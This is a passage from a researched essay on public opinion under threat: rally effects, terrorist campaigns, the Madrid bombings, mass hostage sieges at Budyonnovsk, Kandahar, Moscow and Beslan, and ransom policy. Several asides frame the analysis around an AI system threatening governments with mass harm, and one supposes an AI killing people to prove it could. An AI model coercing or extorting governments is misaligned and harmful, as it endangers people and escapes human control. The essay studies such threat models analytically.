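| Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 | 51% | 67% | 15 weeks |
| Embassy hostages seized in Iran, 1979 | 38% | 51% | 16 weeks |
| Start of the Gulf War against Iraq, 1991 | 64% | 82% | 41 weeks |

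The shortest rally on the full list lasted five weeks. Gallup warned that its durations for rallies in the early decades were unreliable because it polled less often then.

Gallup attributed seven of the sixteen rallies to hopes of peace. Johnson gained fourteen points when he stopped bombing most of North Vietnam, though he announced in the same speech that he would not run again, which may have won him some sympathy. Nixon gained sixteen when he signed an agreement that left northern troops in the South. So voters may rally behind a leader who makes a concession as well as one who refuses.

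### September 2001

George W. Bush's approval rating was 51 percent on 10 September 2001. It reached 86 percent on 15 September and 90 percent a week later, the highest Gallup had recorded for a president. Fourteen months after the attacks it was still 68 percent.

Most of the increase came from people who had not supported him. Hetherington and Nelson report that approval among Republicans rose only from 89 to 98 percent, because it was already high. Approval rose from 53 to 91 percent among independents and from 28 to 84 percent among Democrats. By October 2002 it had fallen to 45 percent among Democrats but was still 95 percent among Republicans.

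Other attitudes changed less, or for a shorter time. The share of Americans who said they trusted the federal government to do what was right at least most of the time rose from 30 percent in March 2001 to 64 percent two weeks after the attacks. By July 2002 it had almost returned to its old level. In January 2002, pollsters asked the question in two versions. When they mentioned national security and terrorism first, 69 percent expressed trust, but when they mentioned the economy, health care and education, only 38 percent did. Hetherington and Nelson concluded that people had judged the government by its handling of the crisis and then gone back to their usual standards. The share who considered themselves Republicans did not change in the month after the attacks.

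The hijackers had not given the American government an ultimatum, so the rally shows how people reacted to an attack that had already happened. It does not show whether they would have supported refusing a demand if they had known that refusing might lead to 3,000 deaths.

### Why people rally

The oldest explanation is that people rally out of patriotism. The president is head of state as well as head of government, and in a crisis people support him as a symbol of the nation. Brody objected that patriotism could not explain why some crises produced no rally. Approval rose eleven points in 1975, when Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*, but Americans did not rally in 1968, when North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*. Brody thought the public rallied when opposition politicians kept quiet or cautiously supported the president, because journalists then had no criticism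 to report.

Hetherington and Nelson think Brody mistook an effect for a cause, because politicians often keep quiet when they can see that the public has already rallied. John Connally, a Republican candidate for president, criticised Carter the day after the embassy seizure in 1979. The public responded angrily, and Connally soon declared that it was time to rally behind Carter. Hetherington and Nelson also point out that President Ford sent marines to recover the *Mayaguez* in 1975, whereas Johnson left the *Pueblo* in North Korean hands. They conclude that patriotism explains why rallies start and the opposition's silence explains how long they last. Bush's rating among Democrats fell as their leaders attacked him over the economy, but most of those leaders still supported his war on terrorism, which helped to keep his rating above its old level.

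*The Benefit of the Doubt* (Colaresi 2007) offers a less emotional explanation. Voters cannot see secret intelligence, so they have to guess whether a leader is responding to a real danger or serving his own interests. If he would probably be caught and punished for lying, his decision to act is evidence that the danger is real. Colaresi therefore expected the size of American rallies to depend on conditions such as approaching elections, a Congress controlled by the other party and stronger freedom of information laws, and his tests supported this. On this account, a public that rallies may be reasoning sensibly, and a government that kept the evidence for an AI's threat secret might get less support than one whose claims others could check.

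The sociologist Yuval Feinstein compared public reactions to American wars and security crises since 1950. In *Rallying around the President* (2016) he argued that people rallied when they saw a chance to restore national honour after an earlier humiliation, or when the president led an internationally authorised coalition against a foreign country. His book *Rally 'round the Flag* (2022) adds that relatively few crises produced a rally. Extortion is humiliating, so Feinstein's theory suggests that the public might support a leader who resisted it. But the rallies he studied depended on a president calling for military action against a despised national enemy. A government that could not find or strike whoever made the threat would have to ask people to support a refusal without offering a way to hit back.

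### Disputes in 27 countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from famous crises. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) looked at 46 militarised disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The disputes began while pollsters were surveying the 27 countries concerned, so some people gave their opinion of their leader shortly before the dispute and others shortly after. Interviewers had not chosen whom to question first with the dispute in mind, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways, and a difference between their answers can be attributed to the dispute.

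Across 34,118 responses, disputes lowered approval of national leaders on average, though the drop was smaller in some circumstances. Gallup's list had included only the large rises, which makes rallies look more common than they are. But Seo and Horiuchi's average includes many small militarised disputes that most citizens barely notice, and a single enormous rally like the one in 2001 would hardly change it. They also interpret the drop as a penalty for leaders who choose confrontation, whereas a government that receives an ultimatum has not made that choice.

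People sometimes rally around other countries too. *A Rally for Democracy?* (2025) made the same kind of comparison in six countries, before and after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. People interviewed after the invasion thought better of democratic leaders abroad than people interviewed before it. If an AI threatened one country first, that country's government might find sympathy elsewhere, but people can express approval without giving anything up.

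### A threat without a human enemy

Leaders also gained support during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was no enemy to rally against. Yam, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *The rise of COVID-19 cases is associated with support for world leaders*, analysed about 1.4 million daily approval ratings of eleven leaders from the first 120 days of 2020 and found that support rose with the number of cases in each leader's country. According to UNC-Chapel Hill's *COVID-19 shapes approval of leaders* (2020), the average swing was 14 points. American governors gained 15 to 20 points, while President Trump gained much less. Wounded honour does not explain these gains, because the threat was a virus.

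The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky doubted the result, writing in *COVID-19 Cases Counts, Political Support, and Cointegration* (2020) that it struck him as impossible that more cases would bring leaders more support. The statistical problem is that two numbers that both climb for several weeks will appear related even if neither affects the other. Early in 2020, infections, lockdowns and televised speeches by leaders all increased together.

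The Kiel Institute's *Corona politics* gives a more believable account of how support changed. Most governments became more popular in February and March 2020. Where cases kept rising, approval soon fell again, especially if the government had not taken strict measures. After three months, governments in countries with fewer cases had gained 7 points more on average than those in countries where infections were growing fast. In Britain, according to the review *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, people's trust in each other and sense of national unity had almost returned to their earlier levels by September. At first people supported whoever was in charge, but within months they expected protection. A government that refused an AI's demand and then failed to prevent the killing would probably lose support in the same way.

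### Approval, sacrifice and the war with Iran

Approving of a leader is also different from being willing to suffer for his policy, and resolve has to last as long as the pressure does. Carter's approval rating rose after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, then dropped steeply as months passed without the hostages' release.

In 2026 Americans did not rally even at the start. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a CNN poll that weekend, 59 percent of Americans disapproved of the decision to strike and 41 percent approved (Agiesta and Edwards-Levy 2026, *CNN poll*). Approval was 77 percent among Republicans, 32 percent among independents and 18 percent among Democrats. In 2001, 92 percent of Americans had supported sending troops to Afghanistan, and 76 percent had supported the invasion of Iraq when it began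 in 2003, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes History With How Much Americans Hate His War*.

Opinion did not improve, and around the beginning of May, 61 percent called the war a mistake in a poll for the Washington Post and ABC News. Common Dreams' *61% of Americans See Trump's Iran War as 'Mistake'* (2026) noted that disapproval had taken more than three years to reach this level over Iraq and six over Vietnam. Common Dreams is a progressive news site that opposes the war, but the poll was not its own. Cassier's *The myth of rally round the flag* (2026) suggested that the rally effect might be "more myth than reality," which goes too far given the rally in 2001.

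Each of the explanations above can account for the missing rally. Democrats criticised the war from the start. Most respondents to CNN's poll did not trust Trump to make the right decisions about using force, 60 percent thought he had no clear plan, and only 27 percent thought he had tried hard enough at diplomacy. Iran had not recently attacked or humiliated the United States, and 54 percent expected the strikes to make Iran more of a threat. The case is therefore better evidence of how the public reacts to a war that a president chose to start than of how it would treat a president under threat.

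The wording of the questions also mattered a great deal. In November 2026, 45 percent of Americans approved of "the U.S. military actions taken against Iran this year," according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll at about the same time, only 26 percent approved of the way Trump was handling Iran. Many people who disliked the war would have accepted more of it as long as few Americans died. In the Reagan Institute poll, 55 percent would support expanding the air and naval campaign if no ground troops took part, including 34 percent of those who disapproved of the actions so far. Only 34 percent of all respondents would support a large ground force.

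They were less willing to make sacrifices for it. UA.News's *Poll* reports that in a YouGov survey taken before the November elections, 56 percent said the government should put avoiding price rises ahead of achieving Trump's goals in Iran, and 22 percent said the opposite. Iran had blocked oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and petrol cost more than four dollars a gallon in the summer. In late July only about a fifth of Americans wanted to continue military action, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Big Gamble Blows Up in His Face in Devastating Poll*. Eighteen American service members had died by then. These harms are tiny compared with mass death, and Americans were not sheltering from bombs as Ukrainians and Iranians were. But the goals also mattered less to them. People who will not pay more for petrol to weaken a distant enemy might still endure a great deal to keep control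 of their own country.

### Do attacks make voters concede?

Terrorists usually attack first and hope that the threat of more attacks will change policy, so their campaigns come closer than wars do to testing whether voters yield. Researchers who counted the results of whole campaigns reached opposite conclusions.

Pape, who had argued that bombing civilians rarely makes governments give in, thought suicide terrorism was more effective. In 2003 he reported that six of the eleven suicide campaigns he studied led to significant policy changes. He argued that democracies were especially vulnerable because voters are sensitive to civilian deaths, though he thought attackers won only modest concessions. Max Abrahms examined 28 groups in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) and found that they achieved their political goals only 7 percent of the time. He also objected that ten of Pape's eleven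 campaigns took place in just three countries, Israel, Turkey and Sri Lanka.

Abrahms found that groups which mainly attacked civilians never got what they wanted. He suggested that people infer a group's aims from its actions. If it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society, even if its stated demand is limited, and they see no point in granting the demand. In the inequality, killing civilians raises *q*, the chance of harm after compliance. An AI would face the same difficulty if it killed people to prove that it could.

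These counts compare groups with very different aims in very different countries. Gould and Klor (2010), in *Does Terrorism Work?*, studied a single conflict. They used surveys of Jewish Israelis, excluding residents of the West Bank and Gaza, taken before each of the six elections from 1988 to 2006 to measure whether people would give up territory for peace. They compared changes over time in 18 districts with different numbers of deaths from terrorism, which controlled for lasting differences between districts and any change that affected the whole country equally.

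People in districts with more deaths from attacks became more willing to give up territory. The effect was strongest in groups that usually supported the right. It weakened as deaths increased, and beyond a certain point each additional death made people less willing to concede. Deaths had passed that point in seven of the 102 combinations of district and election year studied, five of them districts outside Jerusalem in 2003. In six of the seven, people were still more willing to concede than they would have been without the attacks. The exception was Jerusalem in 2003, where the attacks as a whole made people less willing.

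The wording of the survey question changed over the years, but Gould and Klor got similar results when they used only the surveys with the same wording. They compared districts, so they measured the additional effect of being close to the violence. If an attack in Tel Aviv hardened opinion equally throughout Israel, their comparison would not detect it. They also did not test whether non-violent pressure would have won more.

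Attacks also increased support for parties that opposed concessions. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, found that an attack in an Israeli town within three months of an election raised the right's share of the vote there by 1.35 percentage points. Gould and Klor saw the same tendency, but argued that the right had become readier to compromise, so a voter could move towards compromise and still choose a right-wing party. In 2003 Israelis re-elected Ariel Sharon, a right-wing prime minister known for his hard line, and two years later he withdrew Israeli settlers and soldiers from Gaza. Historians disagree about how far terrorism caused the withdrawal, but it shows that a government elected by hawkish voters will not necessarily refuse concessions.

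Rocket fire from Gaza lets researchers separate the effect of a threat from the effect of an attack. Palestinian groups have fired rockets at southern Israel since 2001, and as the rockets improved, more towns came within range at each election. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and Voting*, found that right-wing parties won 2 to 6 percentage points more in towns within range than in towns outside it. They attribute this to the threat. Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, used compensation claims for damaged property to measure how much rocket fire each town suffered between 1999 and 2015. A thousand more claims raised the right's share by about 4 points, while being within range had little effect. If Elster is right, an unfulfilled threat changes votes much less than an attack does, and voters might not harden until some of the harm had occurred.

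### Madrid, March 2004

Spain is the most often cited example of voters giving in to terrorism. On 11 March 2004, ten bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spain held a general election three days later. Prime Minister José María Aznar was retiring, and most polls had put his conservative People's Party ahead by several points. The Socialists won with 42.6 percent of the vote to the People's Party's 37.7.

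Aznar had sent about 1,300 soldiers to Iraq, although around 90 percent of Spaniards opposed the war. The Socialist leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, had promised long before the bombing to bring them home unless the United Nations took charge in Iraq by 30 June 2004. On 18 April, the day after he took office, he ordered them home without waiting for the deadline, and they had left by the end of May.

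Some American politicians accused Spanish voters of appeasing terrorists. The timing of the bombings gave the accusation some support, and so did a text that Norwegian researchers had found on a jihadist website. Its anonymous author had written in late 2003 that Spain was the weakest member of the coalition in Iraq, that it could bear two or three blows at most, and that militants should make use of the coming election. In 2007 the political scientists William Rose and Rysia Murphy presented the Madrid bombings as an exception to Abrahms's finding that terrorism fails.

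Others think voters were punishing the government for misleading them. Within hours, ministers blamed the Basque separatist group ETA, and at Spain's request the UN Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. That day the police found a van containing detonators and a tape of verses from the Koran, but ministers went on naming ETA as the main suspect. On the evening before the vote, after the police had arrested several Moroccans, thousands of people protested outside the governing party's offices and demanded the truth. An ETA attack might have helped Aznar's party, which was known for its hard line against the group, but an attack in response to the Iraq war would remind people of his least popular decision.

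The bombing seems to have brought out people who might otherwise have stayed at home. Turnout rose from 69 percent in 2000 to 76 percent, and the Socialists gained about three million votes while the People's Party lost only some 600,000. Valentina Bali analysed voter surveys in *Terror and Elections* (2007) and found that the attacks had mobilised people who often did not vote, as well as those on the left and in the centre, and had led some others to switch parties. In *Voting after the Bombings* (2011), José García Montalvo compared the votes of residents with those of Spaniards abroad, many of whom had posted their ballots before 11 March. He adjusted for how the two groups had differed at earlier elections and concluded that the bombing had changed the result. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that the Socialists would have won anyway, but it cannot show whether the additional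 voters feared more bombs or were angry with the government.

Even if fear changed some votes, withdrawal was an unusually easy concession. Most voters and the incoming government already wanted it, so *C*, the cost of the demand itself, was close to zero or even negative. Zapatero did not end every deployment the jihadists objected to, and he later sent more soldiers to Afghanistan. The election also did not end the danger immediately. On 2 April railway workers found a bomb on the high-speed line between Madrid and Seville, and the next day seven suspects blew themselves up in a flat that police had surrounded, killing an officer.

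Spaniards had faced a much more explicit ultimatum in July 1997. ETA kidnapped Miguel Ángel Blanco, a 29-year-old town councillor from Aznar's party, and gave the government 48 hours to move ETA's prisoners to jails in the Basque Country. Aznar refused. Huge crowds marched to demand Blanco's release, but they directed their anger at ETA rather than the government. ETA shot him when the deadline passed, and millions of people across Spain, including many in the Basque Country, protested against ETA.

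## 1995 to 2004: Hundreds of hostages at once

At Budyonnovsk, Kandahar, Moscow and Beslan, armed groups held between about 150 and 2,000 people at once and could plainly kill most of them. These are the hostage cases closest to a threat of mass harm. Russia made concessions at Budyonnovsk, and India did at Kandahar. Russia used force to end the sieges in Moscow and Beslan.

| | Budyonnovsk, June 1995 | Kandahar, December 1999 | Moscow theatre, October 2002 | Beslan, September 2004 |
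|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages | About 2,000 | 185 at first, later about 155 | More than 900 | 1,128, some 800 of them children |
| Demand | End the war in Chechnya | Free 36 prisoners and pay $200 million | Withdraw from Chechnya | Withdraw from Chechnya and recognise its independence |
| Duration | Five days | Seven days | About 57 hours | 52 hours |
| What the government tried | Assaults, then talks | Talks | Talks through intermediaries, then gas and an assault | Talks through intermediaries, then an assault |
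| What it granted | Ceasefire, peace talks, safe passage | Three prisoners | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deaths | 129 to 166 | 1 | About 130 | About 330 |

### Budyonnovsk

In June 1995, six months into Russia's war with separatists in Chechnya, the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev took more than 100 fighters through some twenty Russian checkpoints to the southern city of Budyonnovsk. Their drivers were dressed as Russian soldiers. The fighters killed up to 41 people in the streets and herded about 2,000 into the hospital. When officials did not bring journalists there at the agreed time, they shot five hostages.

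Russian special forces attacked at dawn on 17 June and several more times that day but failed to take the building, and many hostages died in the crossfire of the first assault. President Yeltsin was at a summit in Canada, so the decision fell to his prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, who let the human rights campaigner Sergei Kovalyov negotiate. According to Caucasian Knot's *Failure to assault hospital in Budyonnovsk led to signing agreement with Basaev* (2015), Kovalyov took two hours to persuade Basayev to drop his demand for an immediate withdrawal of Russian troops. Russians then watched on television as Chernomyrdin telephoned Basayev and agreed to a ceasefire and peace talks.

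To get home safely, Basayev took more than 100 volunteers, including journalists and members of parliament, on the buses to Chechnya with his men as a guarantee that the army would not attack. He freed the volunteers on arrival. The promise of safe passage was believable because breaking it would have killed Russians.

Russia made a concession but did not capitulate, since its troops stayed in Chechnya. The talks still gave the Chechens time to regroup and rearm. The fighting resumed, and in August 1996 Russia agreed to leave after the separatists retook the Chechen capital. Basayev briefly served as Chechnya's prime minister and later claimed responsibility for both the theatre siege and Beslan. Russian forces reportedly killed more than 40 of the Budyonnovsk raiders over the following years.

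### Kandahar

On 24 December 1999 five members of Harkat-ul-Mujahideen, a Pakistani group fighting Indian rule in Kashmir, hijacked an Indian Airlines flight from Kathmandu to Delhi. The aircraft stood at Amritsar, in India, for about 45 minutes, but officials in Delhi failed to stop it leaving. In Dubai the hijackers released 27 passengers and the body of a man they had stabbed. They then flew to Kandahar in Afghanistan, where the ruling Taliban surrounded the aircraft with armed men and would not let Indian commandos attempt a rescue.

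The hijackers probably wanted Masood Azhar freed more than any other prisoner. He was a cleric, and his brother was one of the hijackers. Azhar's supporters had already taken hostages twice to try to free him. In 1994 Indian police rescued four Western tourists and jailed one of the kidnappers, Ahmed Omar Saeed Sheikh. In 1995 another group seized six tourists in Kashmir, and India refused to exchange prisoners for them. One escaped, the kidnappers beheaded another, and the other four never came back.

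This time most of the hostages were Indian. Their relatives demonstrated outside the prime minister's residence and interrupted ministers' press conferences. They also asked why the hostages deserved less than the home minister's daughter, whom the government had saved in 1989 by releasing five militants. An earlier concession can therefore encourage demands from a government's own citizens as well as its enemies, which makes *F*, the harm from further demands, larger than a count of later kidnappings would suggest.

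Indian negotiators reduced the list to three men: Azhar, Sheikh and a Kashmiri militant, Mushtaq Ahmed Zargar. The foreign minister flew to Kandahar with them on 31 December, and the hijackers released everyone and left. If Azhar was the main demand, India gave in, though it conceded much less than the hijackers had first asked for.

Azhar founded a new group, Jaish-e-Mohammed, within weeks. India blamed it for the December 2001 attack on its parliament, which killed nine people and set off the crisis in which India made the nuclear threat described earlier. Azhar was one of twenty suspects India told Pakistan to hand over. In 2019 a bomber from his group killed 40 Indian police officers in Kashmir. A Pakistani court sentenced Sheikh to death for the 2002 murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, but a higher court overturned the murder conviction in 2020. Zargar lives freely in Pakistan.

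Other men might have led similar attacks if Azhar had stayed in prison, so nobody can say how many of these deaths the exchange caused. The Indian government evidently regretted the exchange. Like West Germany and Japan after their concessions, it hardened its policy, and in 2005 it ruled out bargaining over hijackers' demands. There seem to be no published polls from the week of the hijacking, and the demonstrators had relatives on board, so they were not a representative sample of Indian opinion.

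### The Moscow theatre

More than 40 Chechen fighters, eighteen of them wearing suicide belts, seized a Moscow theatre during a musical on 23 October 2002. Russia had sent its army back into Chechnya three years earlier. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the captors first demanded that the army withdraw completely, then reduced their demands. One told a journalist that they would accept withdrawal from any single district and a public statement by President Putin that he would stop the hostilities. Another asked for a phone call between Putin and the separatist president, Aslan Maskhadov. These last demands were close to what Chernomyrdin had granted in 1995. The government offered only to spare the captors' lives.

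Early on 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. The captors had explosives equivalent to about 76 kilograms of TNT, enough to kill or seriously injure most of the people in the auditorium, but did not set them off. The gas killed almost all the hostages who died. Rescue workers and hospitals had prepared for blast wounds because commanders had not told them about the gas. One doctor testified that fourteen patients died at his hospital within half an hour, and that only one other died after more antidote arrived.

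The judges accepted the decision to storm the theatre. They thought Russia would have lost control of some of its territory by withdrawing even partially. They refused to give a general answer on whether governments should bargain with terrorists, because rigid rules might weaken a government's position in negotiations. But *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M* (Odynova, 2011) reports that they found the authorities had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue badly.

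A rough calculation supports the judges' view of the assault. The operation killed about one hostage in seven. If the explosives would have killed everyone, storming the theatre could be expected to kill fewer people than waiting, as long as the chance of an explosion without an assault was greater than one in seven. Better medical care would have strengthened the case for the assault. But nobody knew the chance of an explosion. The hostages' relatives argued in court that the captors had time to detonate their bombs after smelling the gas and did not. The judges called it speculation to credit the captors with mercy, since they may have been disoriented or waiting for orders.

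### Beslan

On 1 September 2004 at least 32 attackers surrounded a ceremony for the new school year in Beslan, in southern Russia. They forced children, parents and teachers into the gymnasium and hung bombs above the hostages' heads. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), the attackers threatened to kill fifty hostages for every attacker killed, and shot or blew up sixteen men on the first day.

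The captors named four people they would talk to, including the presidents of two Russian republics, and refused to negotiate unless all four came. Only Ruslan Aushev, a former president of neighbouring Ingushetia, went in. He brought out about 26 mothers and babies, along with a letter from Basayev to Putin. In return for withdrawal and independence, Basayev promised an end to terrorism in Russia for "the next ten or fifteen years", but he gave Putin no reason to believe him.

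Shortly after one o'clock on 3 September, two explosions hit the gymnasium. Survivors and investigators still dispute what caused them. Hostages ran, the captors fired at them, and the commander ordered an assault. Troops used grenade launchers and flame-throwers, and witnesses also saw tanks fire at the school while hostages were inside. Nearly three in ten of the hostages died. Gavron and Clifford (2017), whose organisation had represented some of the victims, report in *Victims placed at the centre in Beslan School Siege Judgment* that the European judges found Russia had violated the right to life of 409 victims.

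Intermediaries were trying to bring Maskhadov to Beslan when the explosions happened. No one knows whether he would have come or could have persuaded the attackers to leave.

### The number of lives did not decide the outcome

Whether officials thought force could work is a better guide to these outcomes than the number of people in danger. Russia conceded at Budyonnovsk only after its assaults had failed. India conceded for about 155 people at Kandahar, where the Taliban made an assault impossible. Russia granted nothing for the adults in the Moscow theatre or even for the children at Beslan, and in both places special forces could reach the building.

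These four sieges suggest a pattern but are too few to establish it. Three of them belong to one conflict, and Basayev led or claimed responsibility for all three, so they aren't independent tests. All four are famous because they were so large, and sieges that ended quietly might look different. In all four, everyone in danger was in one known place, and most officials and voters were safe, so these cases don't show how a government would respond to a threat against people it could neither locate nor rescue, or against most of its population.

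### What Russians thought afterwards

After Budyonnovsk, the Russian parliament voted no confidence in the government by 241 to 72, but a second vote fell short and the cabinet survived. The interior minister and the head of the security service lost their posts. Members blamed the government for the agreement, but also for letting the raid happen and for the failed assaults, so the vote does not show that Russians opposed the concession. Chernomyrdin's reputation later gained from the concession. Caucasian Knot quotes a political analyst who in 2010 called the rescue of the hostages the greatest achievement of Chernomyrdin's career.

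Russians rallied behind Putin during the theatre siege. In a poll of 1,600 Russians taken from 25 to 28 October 2002, 85 percent approved of his handling of it, according to Interfax's *President's action in hostage crisis supported by 85% of Russians*. The interviews began a day before the assault, so some respondents answered without knowing how the siege would end.

Opinion on the war hardened as well. Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Say Talk, Not More War* (2002) reported that in May 2002, 62 percent of Russians wanted peace negotiations with the Chechen leadership and 31 percent wanted to continue the military operation. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey Results, Again* reported that during and just after the siege, 45 percent still wanted negotiations and 46 percent wanted to continue the operation. The question was the same both times, so the siege probably caused much of the shift,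 though five months had passed.

Approval of the operation outlasted trust in the official account. A year later, 63 percent still judged the authorities' actions positively, although 37 percent thought the gas had killed the hostages and 26 percent blamed the terrorists, according to Caucasian Knot's *91 per cent of Russians find it possible that events similar to* (2003). Jamestown Foundation's *Levada Poll Reveals Russian Doubts Regarding the Dubrovka Siege* reported that by 2006, 51 percent believed the authorities were telling only part of the truth and another 25 percent believed they were hiding it.

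Russians became less critical of how the authorities handled Beslan. In September 2004, 61 percent said the authorities had not done enough to prevent casualties, but ten years later only 24 percent said so (The Moscow Times' *Fewer Russians Blame Authorities for Deaths in Beslan Attack* (2014)). By 2024, 67 percent thought the authorities had done everything possible to save the hostages, the highest share recorded, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Opinion kept softening even though the European judgment of 2017 had made the facts look worse for the government. In 2014, pollsters attributed a similar softening of opinion about the theatre siege to the conflict in Ukraine (Caucasian Knot's *Levada Centre": situation in Ukraine affects Russians' opinion about Dubrovka terror act* (2014)). None of these questions was about whether Russia should have accepted the captors' demands.

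### Did Budyonnovsk harden Russian policy?

A common account is that the humiliation of 1995 taught Russian leaders never to bargain again. The best evidence for it comes from January 1996, when Yeltsin and Chernomyrdin were both still in office. Chechen fighters copied Basayev and seized a hospital in Kizlyar, in the Russian republic of Dagestan. Local officials gave them buses to leave, but the army stopped the convoy at the village of Pervomayskoye and bombarded the village with rockets while hostages were still there. In July 1998, still under Yeltsin, Russia adopted a law that barred negotiators from considering terrorists' political demands. *New Rules for Fighting Terrorism* (Golovanov, 2006) dates that law's successor to March 2006. The successor's principles include the "inadmissibility of political concessions to terrorists", in the translation on Legislationline, an online collection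 of laws.

Two weeks before Beslan, the regional interior ministry warned its officers that fighters planned to take hostages in an attack "similar to that in Budennovsk" and then demand a withdrawal from Chechnya. On the morning of the Beslan attack, one unarmed policewoman was at the school ceremony.

But Russia conceded in 1995 only after its assaults had failed, so its later refusals may owe as much to better means of attack as to a new rule. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war and preparing for an election in 1996. *Trust is key to Chechen peace* (Times Higher Education, June 1996) noted that a peace deal may have improved his chances. Putin rose to power in 1999 by promising to crush the separatists, after Basayev invaded Dagestan and bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 293 people. By 2004 the separatists had lost the second war, as the dissenting judges Hajiyev and Dedov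 pointed out in *Case of Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, so negotiating would have meant giving away something Russia had already won.

Control of television had changed too. In 1995 the private channel NTV attacked officials for contradicting each other about the raid, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow's Changing Story on Budennovsk* (1995). The state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001. At Beslan, a state television executive on the crisis staff dealt with journalists. Official sources put the number of hostages at 354, although a hostage sent out with a note had reported more than 1,000. Officials also told the families that the captors had made no demands, so the families didn't know what they could ask their government to do. Relatives in Delhi had been able to press for an exchange because they knew what the hijackers wanted. Some survivors of Beslan said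 the false number enraged the captors, who refused them water and told them that no more than 350 of them should be left.

Russia's refusal in 2002 did not prevent Beslan. Hajiyev and Dedov called Beslan the last attack on such a scale. A second refusal may have convinced the separatists to stop, but Russian forces killed Maskhadov in 2005, and Basayev died in an explosion in 2006. As in South America in the 1970s, the government was destroying the group while refusing its demands, so we cannot tell which of the two ended the sieges.

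## 2001 to 2026: Ransoms, prisoner exchanges and digital extortion

RAND's researchers could compare only a handful of countries in the 1970s. After 2001, armed groups in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and the Sahara kidnapped hundreds of Western aid workers, journalists and contractors. The American and British governments said they would not pay ransoms, while several governments in continental Europe reportedly paid and denied it. This difference let researchers test whether refusing to pay protects a country's citizens.

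### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries whose governments reportedly paid ransoms, most of them EU members such as France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

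Kidnappings of foreigners are rare, so the researchers used a Poisson model, which suits small counts of events, to estimate how the expected number of kidnappings changed after captors had won concessions. Kidnappers' behaviour can shift abruptly, for example when a new group appears, so the researchers estimated the dates of any shifts from the data instead of choosing them in advance.

They found that captors' successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the set of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978. Killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which goes against Jenkins's view that the kidnappers' fate matters most. Todd Sandler said of concessions, "You're essentially trading one for one" (Horner 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*). He and Brandt had reached a similar result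 in 2009.

Jenkins reports how often captors won something in each period:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly paid | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, captors won concessions for American hostages more often than for continental European ones, partly because other governments made the concessions and partly because of Reagan's dealings with Iran. Even after 2001, captors won concessions in about one in ten cases involving countries known for refusing, compared with only about one in four for countries known for paying. The study therefore compares degrees of firmness and cannot show what would happen if a government never conceded.

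### Who gets kidnapped and who comes home

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The Washington think tank collected public information on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most hostages, 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137.

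No-concessions policies did correlate with lower survival. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33 percent of the Britons and 25 percent of the Americans. Captors of all kinds murdered 90 of the Western hostages, 41 of them American. In Syria, the Islamic State freed 14 of 16 continental Europeans and none of the four Americans. It murdered three of the Americans, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity.

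In *Held Hostage*, a study for the US Military Academy at West Point, Loertscher and Milton (2015) likewise found that nationality affected what happened to hostages but not who became one. They describe two aid workers whom militants seized together in Syria in March 2013. Federico Motka, an Italian, came home in May 2014. Four months later the Islamic State beheaded David Haines, who was British.

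These studies conflict partly because they counted different people. Horner's article counted 84 American victims since 2001, while New America counted 225 over almost the same years. New America included people kidnapped by pirates, who want money and care little about where it comes from. Jenkins makes a similar point about the 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database, a public list of attacks. Unknown kidnappers carried out 118 of them, and most of those kidnappers were probably criminals looking for a private ransom. A government's refusal to pay would not deter them.

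The studies also made different comparisons. New America compared countries with each other, without adjusting for how many of their citizens lived or worked where kidnappers operated. If Americans greatly outnumbered Italians in Iraq, similar numbers of hostages could mean that kidnappers preferred Italians. But kidnappers often seize whoever is within reach, and al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa operated in former French colonies with many French residents, so it may have taken French hostages because they were nearby. Brandt and colleagues followed the same sets of countries over time, which avoids some of this problem. But a group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and kidnap more people, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other.

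Both findings could also be true. A ransom for a Frenchman might encourage a group to kidnap more Westerners of every nationality. Kidnappings would then increase after concessions, as Brandt and colleagues found, while citizens of paying countries would face no greater risk than others, as New America found. Loertscher and Milton mention this possibility.

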